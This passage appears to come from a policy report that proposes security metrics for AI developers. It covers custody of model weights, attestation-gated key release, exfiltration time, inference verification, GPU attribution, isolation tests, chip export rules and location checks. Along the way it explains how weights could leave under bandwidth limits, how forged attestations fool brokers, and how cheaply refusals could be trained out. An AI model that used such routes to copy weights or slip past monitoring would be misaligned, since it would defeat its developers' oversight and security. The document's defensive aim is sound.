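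Exercises can supply some of the missing evidence. Nevo proposes quarterly "live-fire" attacks on important AI systems, led by the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command. The attackers would use physical intrusion, insiders' credentials and software flaws unknown to the vendor, which commercial testers can't fully imitate. If all four attacks in a year failed, the true success rate of such attacks could still be as high as 53 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/4)). The exercises would be more useful for finding routes that work, since one successful theft is enough to lower the security level.

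Critics of written security levels cite Goodhart's law, arguing that a company can satisfy every item and remain insecure. RAND accepts that an overly prescriptive framework can distract an organisation from its own needs. It responds that each level is defined by the attackers a system can withstand, and that the listed measures are a starting point for security teams to adapt. The lists also include some tests of whether the security works. At SL4, for example, a company has to try to steal its own weights, by hand and with automated tools.

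That reply works only if companies report the results of those attempts. A completed checklist proves little, but a company without most of the SL3 measures is unlikely to stop a crime syndicate in some other way. Companies can use the list to find gaps with little effort, and base the level they report on the results from the tested routes.

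## Custody of model weights: copies, access and routes out

The example company stayed at SL2 because it failed to keep custody of an old checkpoint. To have custody of a model's weights, a company has to know where every copy is, who or what can use it, and under what conditions. It registers each copy, encrypts it, limits who and what can decrypt it, records each use, limits what can leave, and destroys it once nobody needs it. Developers describe many of these controls in public but don't seem to publish figures for them, so the metrics and results that follow are illustrative unless they come from a named source.

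### Finding every copy

A copy register lists the location, owner, encryption key and planned deletion date of each stored copy. It should include checkpoints, backups, fine-tuned versions and quantized versions, which use fewer bits per weight to make the model cheaper to run. A busy service also loads the weights into the memory of many chips, and these copies change throughout the day, so it makes more sense to register the cluster than each copy.

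Engineers need a way to tell which model a stray file belongs to. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a signing format in which a manifest lists the cryptographic hash of every file in a model, and one digital signature covers the whole list. If a stray file's hash is in a manifest, the file is an exact copy of one of that model's files. But quantizing, retraining or encrypting the weights changes the hash, so engineers should also look for any unexplained file large enough to hold a model.

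The main metric for this step is the number of unregistered copies that a search finds. A low number may mean that few exist or that the search was poor, and a second search helps to tell which. Suppose one team scans the storage systems and finds 24 unregistered copies. Another team checks job logs and finds 20, including 16 that the first team also found. The first team found 80 per cent of the second team's copies. If it found the same share of all unregistered copies, there are 24 ÷ 0.8 = 30 in total. The two teams found 28 between them, so about two are still missing.

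Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The method assumes that the two searches are independent. That is optimistic here, because a copy on a forgotten machine is hard for both teams to find, so the true number of missing copies is probably higher than two.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic published an inventory of the models it serves, sorted into categories such as legacy models, internal models and models that customers have fine-tuned. Categories are enough for a risk assessment, but a custody register must list every copy, because a thief needs only one. The inventory also shows how widely a commercial model can spread. Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4.6 directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Claude Gov, a separate line for national security work whose most capable base model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, ran on Amazon's Secret and Top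 Secret clouds. A company should count the copies held by each cloud provider and partner separately, because it usually can't search their machines.

### Who and what can decrypt the weights

Encryption protects a copy of the weights only if the key is stored elsewhere, so a useful first metric is the share of registered copies whose keys are on a separate system. Once that share is close to 100 per cent, custody mostly means controlling the keys.

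By May 2025 Anthropic had automated the two-party control it recommended in 2023. Staff must also log in with a physical security key, and each permission expires automatically. The table shows how a company with a similar procedure might report on a quarter.

| Metric | Calculation | Illustrative result |
|---|---|---|
| Standing access | People and services that can decrypt weights at any time without asking | 12 people, 85 services |
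| Second-person approval | Decryptions by people that a second person approved ÷ all decryptions by people | 188 of 200 (94%) |
| Age of unused permissions | Days since the holder last used each permission | Median 40, longest 410 |
| Recorded use | Decryptions with a named user or service and a purpose ÷ all decryptions | 9,700 of 10,000 (97%) |

The denominators for approval and recorded use should come from the system that holds the keys, because the approval system's own records would show 100 per cent every quarter. The 12 decryptions without approval matter more than the percentage. They need to be investigated because they may be emergencies at night or somebody using a stolen account.

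How well approval works also depends on how carefully the second person reads each request. An approver who sees 40 reasonable requests a week may stop reading them, much as Claude Code's users did with permission prompts. The company can test this by submitting a few requests with obviously inadequate reasons and counting how many the approvers refuse.

Access by services is harder to control than access by people, because a server that answers customers at all hours can't wait for someone to approve its access. Anyone who can change a service's code can also, in effect, use its access. Partly for this reason, Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to the code repositories that contain weights and security infrastructure. A count of people with standing access should therefore include those who have it indirectly. If 9 more people in the example can add themselves to the list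 of 12, and another 40 can change the code of one of the 85 services without review, the total is 61.

Unused permissions are easier to deal with, since removing one disrupts almost no work and gives an attacker one less way to reach the weights. The permission that nobody has used for 410 days probably belongs to someone who changed teams. A company could cancel every permission after 30 idle days, but staff who don't want to reapply may then open the weights once a month just to keep their access.

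A more ambitious approach is to make direct access unnecessary. In February 2026 Anthropic considered a pilot in which staff would use its models only through programming interfaces, even for research and training, and never handle raw weights. It chose two other projects instead. Under such a system, the most useful metric would be the share of jobs that still need raw weights, because someone has to justify each exception.

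### Releasing a key only to approved machines

A company's own approval process is little help once the weights are in someone else's data centre. Attestation, a signed statement from hardware about which device and software are running, can help because the company can refuse to release a decryption key without it.

Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes the Weight Custody Manifest, which the security company OPAQUE released in September 2026 as a preview for developers. The weights stay encrypted on the customer's machine until a key broker, the system that controls the decryption key, releases it. The exchange works like this:

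1. The model's builder signs off on the conditions that the customer's machine has to meet.
2. The program that will run the model starts on that machine and asks the broker for a challenge that works only once.
3. The machine's processor produces an attestation, and so does the GPU if the builder requires it. The attestation ties together the challenge, a measurement of the running program and a transport key for this particular launch.
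4. The broker checks the signatures and the chain of certificates behind them, whether anyone has revoked them, and whether the attestation is fresh.
5. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the decryption key so that only that program can open it. If anything doesn't match, the program gets no key.

The single-use challenge prevents an attacker from recording a legitimate machine's attestation and reusing it later. The measurement would change if someone altered the program, for instance to make it save a decrypted copy of the weights. The builder can also withdraw access later, but that can't recover a copy someone has already decrypted and taken.

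The standard comes with a public test suite of 91 checks in four levels (32, 37, 12 and 10), and the reference software passes all of them. The checks use synthetic certificates to test the protocol's logic and skip cryptographic verification of GPUs, so passing them is no evidence about the chips. The public demonstration has similar limits because it runs the broker and the customer's program in a single ordinary process, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key.

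OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. These runs are more relevant, but OPAQUE is reporting on its own product, and a builder would still have to test the machines it plans to use.

Physical attacks are a more serious problem. A chip signs its attestations with a secret key, and an attacker who extracts that key can sign a false attestation that the broker can't distinguish from a real one. Researchers have documented physical attacks on confidential computing chips, which are meant to keep data hidden from whoever operates the machine. OPAQUE cites this research and doesn't claim to have solved the problem. The problem is worst in the case OPAQUE designed the standard for, where customers keep the machine in their own building and have as long as they like to attack it.

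Attestation also can't make the approved program safe, so a bug in it could leak the weights even if every attestation is genuine. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a similar design and notes that it doesn't cover application vulnerabilities, or network and storage security outside the protected hardware.

A company could report the share of key releases that followed a successful check of both processor and GPU. It could also make separate key requests with an altered program, an expired challenge and a revoked certificate, and measure the share that the broker refuses. Any result below 100 per cent means the broker has a fault.

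### How long the weights take to leave

If a thief gets past the controls on access, the size of the weights still works against him. The time he needs is:

exit time = size of the weights ÷ rate at which data can leave

A model with 1 trillion weights at 2 bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Moving it takes about 44 hours at 100 megabits per second, or about 185 days at 1 megabit per second.

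A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights first. Quantizing them from two bytes to half a byte each shrinks the file to a quarter of its size. This may make the model somewhat worse, but the thief may accept that.

| Size of the copy | 10 gigabits per second | 100 megabits per second | 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 terabytes | 27 minutes | 44 hours | 185 days |
| 0.5 terabytes, after compression | 7 minutes | 11 hours | 46 days |

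Exit time is only useful in comparison with the time the company needs to notice a theft and stop it. Suppose that takes 20 hours, and the limit is 100 megabits per second. A thief who copies the full file has 45 per cent of it when the company cuts him off. A thief who compresses it first finished nine hours earlier. The metric should therefore use the smallest copy worth stealing:

exit margin = exit time of the smallest useful copy ÷ time to detect and stop the transfer

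In the example the margin is 11 ÷ 20, or about 0.6, and the theft succeeds whenever the margin is below 1. At 1 megabit per second it would be about 56. The company should measure the time to detect in exercises where testers move a dummy file of the right size, and it should use the slowest result rather than the average, because one slow response is enough to lose the weights.

The limit on outbound data also has to apply to all servers combined. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If each server has its own limit of 1 megabit per second, together they can send 10 gigabits per second, and the time needed to send out all the weights falls from 185 days to 27 minutes.

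Anthropic introduced preliminary limits of this kind in 2025 and considered them one of its more experimental controls. It expected the limits to become low enough over time to make stealing weights undetected very difficult, even for an attacker who had already compromised much of its systems. To set the limits, the company had to work out how data was leaving, which also improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions. Anthropic did not publish the limits, so outsiders can't calculate an exit time. It has a decent reason to keep them secret, because a thief who knew them could copy data slowly enough to stay under them. A company could instead publish whether its exit margin is above some threshold, such as 10.

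Very low bandwidth limits are impossible on the servers that answer customers. A service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day needs an average of 93 megabits per second. An attacker who controls such a server might hide pieces of the weights in ordinary replies, and a bandwidth limit can't separate the weights from the replies.

### Checking that replies come from the right weights

Inference means running a trained model to produce output, and inference verification checks that particular weights, run correctly, produced a particular output. Given the same weights, prompt and random seed (the number that determines the model's random choices), a model should produce nearly the same reply each time. A second, isolated server can therefore check whether the model would have produced a given reply. Small variations in the arithmetic prevent an exact match, so the checker has to allow for some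 differences. An attacker who wants to go unnoticed can hide information only within the differences the checker allows.

Rinberg and colleagues tested this on open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, they cut the information that an attacker could hide to less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic. For a 1-terabyte model with about 1,000 gigabytes of outgoing traffic a day, they calculate that this would extend the time needed to get the weights out from about one day to more than 200. The check detects tampering and slows a thief but doesn't stop the theft. It needn't double the cost of running a model, because a computer can check a finished reply faster than it can write one. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) adds an alarm that a company can check after every reply without accumulating false alarms, but concludes that very slow leaks can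 still carry out small secrets.

Anthropic also became interested in the idea because it worried that sophisticated attackers might modify its models after training, either to sabotage its work or to make the models serve the attackers' goals. In October 2026 Anthropic reported a working prototype that checks production outputs against the weights that should have produced them. While building it, the company began to sign all its internal token traffic (tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The signing has caught one "extremely rare, benign integrity glitch".

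This is encouraging because nobody planted the glitch, but one catch doesn't show what share of tampering the system would detect. Anthropic doesn't report that rate, though it could measure it by altering some replies on purpose. A company should also report the share of outputs it signs separately from the share it checks against the weights, because a signature shows only that nobody changed the text after a server signed it. An attacker who controls that server can sign any text.

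Cryptographic proofs would give stronger evidence but require much more computing power. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes software that proves a specific model generated a specific reply. Anthropic built it with EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. Producing proofs needs about 72 times as much GPU capacity as ordinary inference. A million such requests a day would generate almost 19 terabytes of proofs daily, more than nine times the size of the 2-terabyte model.

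For now, proofs make more sense for a sample of requests than for all of them. They may be most useful to outside evaluators, who could confirm that the model a company serves is the one they tested. Anthropic cautions that the published paper, the formally verified protocol and the working code may not match exactly.

### Destroying retired copies

It is hard to prove that someone has deleted every copy of a file, especially when old backups exist. If the copies are encrypted, the company can instead destroy the key, which makes every copy encrypted with it unreadable, including forgotten ones. This fails if someone has kept a decrypted copy or a second copy of the key. Each holder should have a separate key, so that the company can make a partner's copy unreadable without losing its own.

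The basic metric is the share of copies due for destruction that the company destroyed on time. If it destroyed 36 of 40, the other four need an owner and a new deadline. To test the 36, someone can try to load a few of them from backup. If any of them loads, a key or a decrypted copy still exists somewhere.

### Anthropic's controls and its cloud partners

Anthropic listed ten notable controls on weights in the February 2026 report, which match most of the steps in custody.

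| Step | Controls that Anthropic lists |
|---|---|
| Keeping copies in place | Rules that stop anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the security perimeter; separation of networks by sensitivity |
| Limiting access | Second-person approval; hardware security keys; approved devices only; approved software only on staff devices; a new login every hour for privileged cloud accounts; refusal of requests from outside approved networks |
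| Recording use | Central logs with automated detection of unusual patterns |
| Limiting what leaves | Caps on the rate of outgoing data |

The access controls are partly meant to stop an attacker from using a stolen login on his own computer. That is easy to test, and the share of such attempts that fail in exercises would be a good metric, but Anthropic publishes no results with its list of controls. The list is also only a selection, so its omission of encryption and a copy register is weak evidence that Anthropic lacks them. For comparison, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls for that level alone.

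People have argued over whether these commitments cover the staff of Anthropic's cloud partners. Anthropic says its 2025 standard, ASL-3, covers "corporate espionage teams" and "internal employees" but excludes "sophisticated" insiders with access to systems that process the weights. If "insider" means only Anthropic's own staff, an engineer at a cloud provider is an outsider. If that engineer stole the weights for the provider, the theft would be corporate espionage, which Anthropic says it is highly protected against. That promise would be hard to keep, because the provider owns the servers, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop their own models.

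If "insider" includes partners' staff, the standard excludes the cloud engineers with the best opportunity to steal the weights. On an intermediate reading, the standard covers engineers who can physically reach the machines but have no authorized access to the weights. The text supports the narrow meaning of "insider" somewhat better, since it refers to internal employees and covers partners in a separate section. That section requires partners to have equivalent controls, including protections against their own insiders, audit logs and approval of access. In February 2026, Anthropic's definition still didn't specify whose insiders it meant.

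For each cloud provider, a company could report how many of the provider's staff could obtain decrypted weights without anyone else's help, and whether that figure rests on the provider's word, an audit or a technical barrier. Some providers now offer such barriers. CoreWeave says in a press release that its customers can keep their own encryption keys and that its staff get access only when a customer authorizes it for a specific need. Customer-held keys protect stored weights better than weights in use, and CoreWeave described its protection for weights in use on NVIDIA's newest hardware as a plan.

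### Capability lost without a copy

A company can do extremely well on all of these metrics and still lose much of the value of its model. The distillation campaigns that American agencies warned about in September 2026 used only the models' outputs and required no decryption.

Limits on outgoing data hardly affect distillation. Ten million replies of 1,000 tokens each, at about 4 bytes per token, come to 40 gigabytes, or 2 per cent of the size of the 2-terabyte model. They leave through a channel the company has to keep open for customers. Inference verification wouldn't help either, because every reply comes from the right weights.

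A company therefore needs separate metrics for distillation, such as the number of replies a campaign collects before the company blocks its accounts. To learn how much those replies are worth, it can train a small model on a similar number of its own outputs and measure how much of the gap closes:

capability recovered = (small model's score after training − score before) ÷ (large model's score − small model's score before)

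If the small model's score rises from 40 to 55 and the large model scores 80, the outputs recovered 15 points of the original 40-point gap, or 38 per cent. A rival with a better starting model or more skilled researchers might do better, so the company should treat this figure as a minimum.

Custody metrics also miss misuse by authorized users, and access like that of the group that reached Mythos Preview through a contractor, since neither involves a new copy. They provide little information about a theft that has already succeeded, because the company's own copies would all still be in the register, encrypted and accounted for, and the stolen one would be on a computer the company can't search.

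## GPU governance: what runs on the chips, who runs it and where they are

Anyone who misuses a model inside a company needs computing time there, so GPU records can reveal misuse that custody metrics miss. To govern its GPUs, a company must know which ones it has, what they are running, whether the machines are sound, and whether one user's work can access another's.

The table gives a metric for each of these, with invented results for a company that has 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 nodes (servers with eight GPUs each). Developers don't seem to publish figures like these.

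| Question | Metric | Illustrative result |
|---|---|---|
| Which chips exist, and where? | GPUs matched to a location ÷ all GPUs bought or rented | 98,500 of 100,000 (98.5%) |
| What runs on them? | GPU-hours with a named owner, project and approved purpose ÷ all GPU-hours | 99% |
| Are the machines sound? | Nodes with current firmware and a valid attestation ÷ all nodes | 7,100 of 12,500 (57%) |
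| Are users separated? | Routes between zones that testers could not cross ÷ routes tested | 11 of 12 (92%) |

### Matching purchases to locations

The number of GPUs bought or rented should come from invoices and cloud contracts, not from the inventory. If 900 of the 1,500 unmatched chips are in transit, 400 are away for repair and 200 are missing, the company should report the 200 separately. If each missing chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, together they could hold up to eight copies of a 2-terabyte model.

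It is also worth searching the network for chips that appear on no invoice. They may belong to a team that bought its own hardware, in which case nobody outside that team will be patching them.

Monitoring software can help with both searches. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service keeps an inventory of data-centre chips, sends alerts and checks the integrity of the hardware. It relies on a small program installed on each server, so a server without it won't show up.

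Rented chips are harder to confirm because the company often has to rely on the provider to say where they are. If 60,000 of the 98,500 matched chips are known only from a cloud bill, the company has strong evidence for the other 38,500. It should report the two groups separately.

### Attributing GPU-hours

A job ID, like those in OpenAI's Control Room, lets a company trace computing time to a person and a purpose. Total GPU-hours should come from the hardware's activity records, because the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, does not record jobs started without it. Idle time can count as attributed if the hardware records confirm that the chips were idle.

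GPU-hours can be converted into operations, the unit that AI laws use for the size of a training run:

operations = chips × peak speed per chip × time × utilization

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. At 40 per cent utilization, a chip with a peak of 10^15 operations per second does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Over a 91-day quarter, the example company's 100,000 chips provide 218 million GPU-hours.

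| Share of the quarter's GPU-hours | GPU-hours | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (the unattributed share) | 2.2 million | 3 × 10^24 |
| 3.2% | 6.9 million | 10^25 |
| 32% | 69 million | 10^26 |
| 100% | 218 million | 3 × 10^26 |

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Both thresholds apply to a single model, so each job record should also name the model it contributed to. Otherwise, a training run split across five projects could look like five small runs.

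The company can use the thresholds to set its target. With 1 per cent of the quarter's hours unattributed, nobody could have hidden a run above the EU threshold in them. Over a year, though, the same share adds up to about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which is enough for such a run. To rule that out, the company would have to keep the unattributed share below 0.8 per cent for the year.

These figures assume 40 per cent utilization. The actual utilization of an unattributed job is unknown, so a cautious company would assume a higher figure for those hours. At 60 per cent, the unattributed 1 per cent of hours comes to 4.7 × 10^24 operations.

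Most misuse would need far less computing than a frontier training run. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so training the refusals out of a trillion-weight model with 10 million tokens of examples would take about 6 × 10^19 operations, or 42 GPU-hours. The company's unattributed GPU time has room for more than 50,000 such jobs. The attribution rate is therefore good evidence against a secret frontier training run but almost none against a small, dangerous job. To detect small jobs, the company could compare its job records with the records of who decrypted weights and count the unattributed jobs that loaded a frontier model, with a target of zero.

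### Checking that the labels are true

A job labelled "evaluation" may be training a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a data centre could prove to outsiders that it hasn't carried out a forbidden training run. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, lets a verifier check it, and shows that the chip-hours not accounted for are too few for such a run. The verifier might rerun some of the declared jobs to see whether they produce the same results.

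A company can use the method internally, and more easily, because its auditors can read the code. If they check 300 jobs chosen at random and find no false labels, then by the 3/n rule up to 1 per cent of all jobs could still have one. Someone hiding a job will pick a label that attracts little attention, so the auditors should also choose some jobs on suspicion, such as an "evaluation" that ran for three weeks.

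A company can also make some kinds of misuse impractical. Scher and Thiergart consider limits on the connections between groups of chips especially promising. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. The group can answer users' questions, but it can't contribute efficiently to a large training run spread over many groups. A company that set up its customer-facing chips this way would have less reason to worry that unattributed hours on them were going to a large training run. However, a group of 128 chips could still do the 42-hour job above in about 20 minutes.

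### Firmware, attestation and patches

Firmware is the low-level software that runs a chip or server before any other program starts. An attacker who alters it can keep access even after all other software is reinstalled. Attestation helps detect this because the company can compare the firmware a chip attests to with a list of approved versions.

In Fleet Intelligence, attestation works only on NVIDIA's Blackwell generation and newer. Older Hopper chips can attest in other ways, including through their confidential-computing mode, but a company that relies only on Fleet Intelligence can't count them as attested. In the example, 5,000 of the 12,500 nodes have Hopper chips.

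| Nodes | Total | Current firmware | Valid attestation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 5,000 | 4,700 | 0 | 0 |
| Blackwell and newer | 7,500 | 7,200 | 7,300 | 7,100 |
| All | 12,500 | 11,900 (95%) | 7,300 (58%) | 7,100 (57%) |

Among the nodes that can attest, 95 per cent meet both conditions, so the larger problem is that the company can't verify the firmware its Hopper nodes report. The firmware column alone would make a manager think the fleet was in good shape, and the 57 per cent figure alone might lead them to blame the operations team for a limit of the tool.

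The patching metric is the number of days from the publication of a fix to its installation. A median hides the slowest machines, which are often in the middle of a long training run that nobody wants to interrupt. For example, if a company patches 90 per cent of its nodes on day 7 and the rest on day 45, when a run ends, the median is 7 days, but the last 10 per cent of nodes account for 42 per cent of the exposure, measured in node-days (one unpatched node for one day). The company should report the slowest time and the total node-days along with the median. Since training runs save checkpoints, it can also record how much training time an earlier restart would have lost, so that a senior manager can decide whether the delay was justified.

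### Isolation between users

Customers, researchers and evaluators often share a fleet, and sometimes a single machine. To test isolation, the company can divide the fleet into zones, give a tester an ordinary account in one zone, and see whether that account can reach data, memory or networks in another. Four zones (serving customers, training, research and evaluation) have 12 routes between them, counting each direction separately.

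In the example, the testers got through on one of the 12 routes, from evaluation to research, through a shared storage folder. This may be the worst route to leave open, because the evaluation zone is where the company runs models without safeguards and has them attempt attacks. The 92 per cent result doesn't show how serious this failure is, so the company should name each route that failed and say how long it had been open. It should also rerun the tests whenever someone changes the network or storage settings.

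Data left in GPU memory needs its own test. A tester writes a recognisable pattern into memory and ends the job, and a second tester looks for the pattern in the next job on the same chip. If the pattern never appears in 500 such handovers, up to 0.6 per cent of handovers could still leak. On a fleet with 10,000 handovers a day, that could be up to 60 leaks a day. The test takes little effort, so it is worth automating and running far more often.

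### Weaknesses that researchers found in 2025

Three published attacks show which of these metrics would have reacted to a real weakness, and which would not.

In July 2025 the security firm Wiz described a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which lets containers use GPUs. A container packages a program with the files it needs and is meant to isolate it from other programs on the same machine. With three lines of configuration, a malicious container could take over the whole server, including other customers' data and models. NVIDIA rated the flaw 9.0 out of 10 for severity and issued a fix. The days-to-patch metric suits a flaw like this. An isolation test would also have exposed the flaw on an unpatched server, but only if the tester knew how to exploit it.

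That month, researchers at the University of Toronto published GPUHammer, an attack on the memory of an NVIDIA A6000. They repeatedly accessed some rows of memory, which flipped bits in neighbouring rows that belonged to another user. A single flipped bit cut one image-recognition model's accuracy from about 80 per cent to 0.1 per cent. NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error correction, a memory setting that repairs such flips but reduces speed somewhat. A node can have current firmware and still have error correction off, so the definition of a sound machine should include important settings. The researchers saw no flips on an A100, a data-centre chip with a different type of memory, which suggests that the largest training clusters were at less risk.

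In the TEE.fail attack on confidential computing, from October 2025, researchers placed a device costing under $1,000 between a server and its memory and extracted the secret keys that sign attestations. They could then undermine NVIDIA's confidential computing for GPUs as well. The software metrics would not have changed, because forged attestations look valid. The attack requires physical access, so the best defence is to know where each machine is and who can open it. A company could report the share of its nodes in buildings where it controls entry or has audited the provider's controls.

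### Export rules and customer checks

Governments also want to know who uses advanced chips. The United States restricts their export to China, but for years it was less clear whether a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a third country. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes earlier official guidance that the export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service.

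In November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued an interim rule to stop companies from using remote access to get around chip export restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send covered chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the centre will provide significant computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

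"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length of the numbers it works with. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that this equals about 750 of NVIDIA's H100 or H200 chips. The rule therefore applies even to customers who, at the speed in the example above, would need a little over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and more than ten years to reach California's.

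The two kinds of threshold also require different records. The EU and California count the total operations used to train a model, whereas the export rule counts how much computing capacity customers can use at once. A data centre operator that records only monthly GPU-hours can't tell whether it exceeded the export threshold for a week.

The capacity of linked data centres is combined. If two sites each provide 400 H100s to Chinese companies, neither exceeds the threshold alone, but once the operator links them so that they share work, they provide 800 chips and need a licence. A change of customers can also push a data centre over the threshold without any new chips being installed. Data centres that exceeded the threshold before the rule took effect on 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

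Chip suppliers will need evidence about their customers' customers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects them to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks who owns or controls its clients. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve that before shipping. A suitable metric is:

verified capacity = capacity rented to customers whose ultimate parent the provider has confirmed ÷ all capacity rented out

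The metric counts capacity, as the legal threshold does, because a few unverified customers may rent a large share of the chips.

The rule is more likely to affect American AI developers when they expand abroad, because it adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States can qualify for an exception, but the exporter then has to report the transaction, so the developer's inventory must match the exporter's reports.

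The interim rule also removed the export classification for AI model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes. That classification came from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced, so removing it may change little in practice.

American policy on chip exports has both tightened and loosened within a year. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that the government would refuse licences for certain chips bound for China with case-by-case review. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that by May officials had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. A compliance figure should therefore include the date of the rules it refers to.

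### Checking where a chip is

Servers in known places can check a chip's location remotely by timing its replies. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes one millisecond or less, the chip must be within about 100 kilometres of the server. Extra delay can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer. The check fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key, because another machine in the permitted place can then send the replies instead.

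Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not always Singapore from the Malaysian state of Johor, which is across a narrow strait. The checks also can't show that a chip has stayed in the same building.

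On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The company said the tool covers over 100,000 data-centre GPUs, but gave no total to compare this with. The figure is about one-ninth of the number of chips that American officials had approved for Chinese buyers alone. NVIDIA gave no start date for the requirement. It also hasn't disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what the penalties are, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. NVIDIA says it will keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

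### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make some form of checking compulsory through the Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025. The original text, published by the House Select Committee on China, would have required location verification on covered chips within 180 days. A July 2025 draft on the House Rules Committee's website also accepted other methods, such as regular site audits and certifications by American companies that all their chips are accounted for.

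In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a lighter version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that this version did not require companies to install location tracking or remote shutdown and allowed the Commerce Secretary to waive some requirements. Another version, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, starts with a government assessment of which mechanisms could work.

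Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders had agreed by early December 2026 to attach the Act to the annual defence bill. The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. It isn't law yet, but its chances are good because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. However, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Trump administration had not endorsed the measure.

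If the final text allows inventory monitoring as an alternative to tracking, a company that already matches the GPUs it has bought to their locations may have most of what it needs to comply. The Commerce Department would still have to decide what evidence to accept.

### Internal control and government verification

A company counts its own GPU-hours to find mistakes, forgotten jobs and the occasional dishonest employee. A government verifying that count has to consider that the whole company may be lying, so although it can use the same records, it needs evidence that the company couldn't have forged. A 99 per cent attribution rate may therefore satisfy the company's board but give a foreign inspector little assurance.

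Critics of government verification worry that it would expose companies' secrets, because an inspector who can rerun a company's jobs sees its code, data and perhaps its weights. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the reruns could take place in a data centre that all sides trust, but they call this "a tall order". Location checks reveal much less, especially if a chip reports only its general area. Hardware that confirms facts about a job without disclosing its contents would help more, but like most of the methods Scher and Thiergart discuss, it needs years of development. Physical inspection could start immediately if governments allowed it.

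Customers also fear that a monitoring tool could become a way to switch their chips off. NVIDIA says Fleet Intelligence can only observe, and TechSpot confirms that it cannot disable a GPU. In December 2025, NVIDIA also said that installation would be optional and that the program on customers' servers would be open source. Customers can still inspect what the program sends, but installation is no longer optional for neoclouds outside the United States. That change gives buyers more reason than they had a year ago to doubt that the tool will stay limited to observation.

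Eastland reports that an industry group including NVIDIA had also objected that chip tracking was untested and possibly infeasible. NVIDIA's decision to require a tracking tool weakens that objection, though it doesn't show that the tool would work against a determined smuggler.

The cost to the government looks small. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2026) estimated that the House bill would require ten more full-time staff at BIS and cost $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Those employees would write regulations, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. Ten people could not also inspect data centres around the world, so chip makers and their customers would probably do most of the checking and bear most of its cost. Supporters can reply that a company needs an accurate inventory for its own security anyway, but this justifies the cost of counting chips better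 than the cost of proving the count to a government.

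## Logging and monitoring: how much activity anyone looks at

A job record may show that an AI agent used 40 GPU-hours on an approved project, but not what the agent did. To find out, a company has to log the agent's instructions, reasoning and commands, and check the logs. People can't read nearly that many logs, so companies use a model to check them and pass suspicious sessions to staff.

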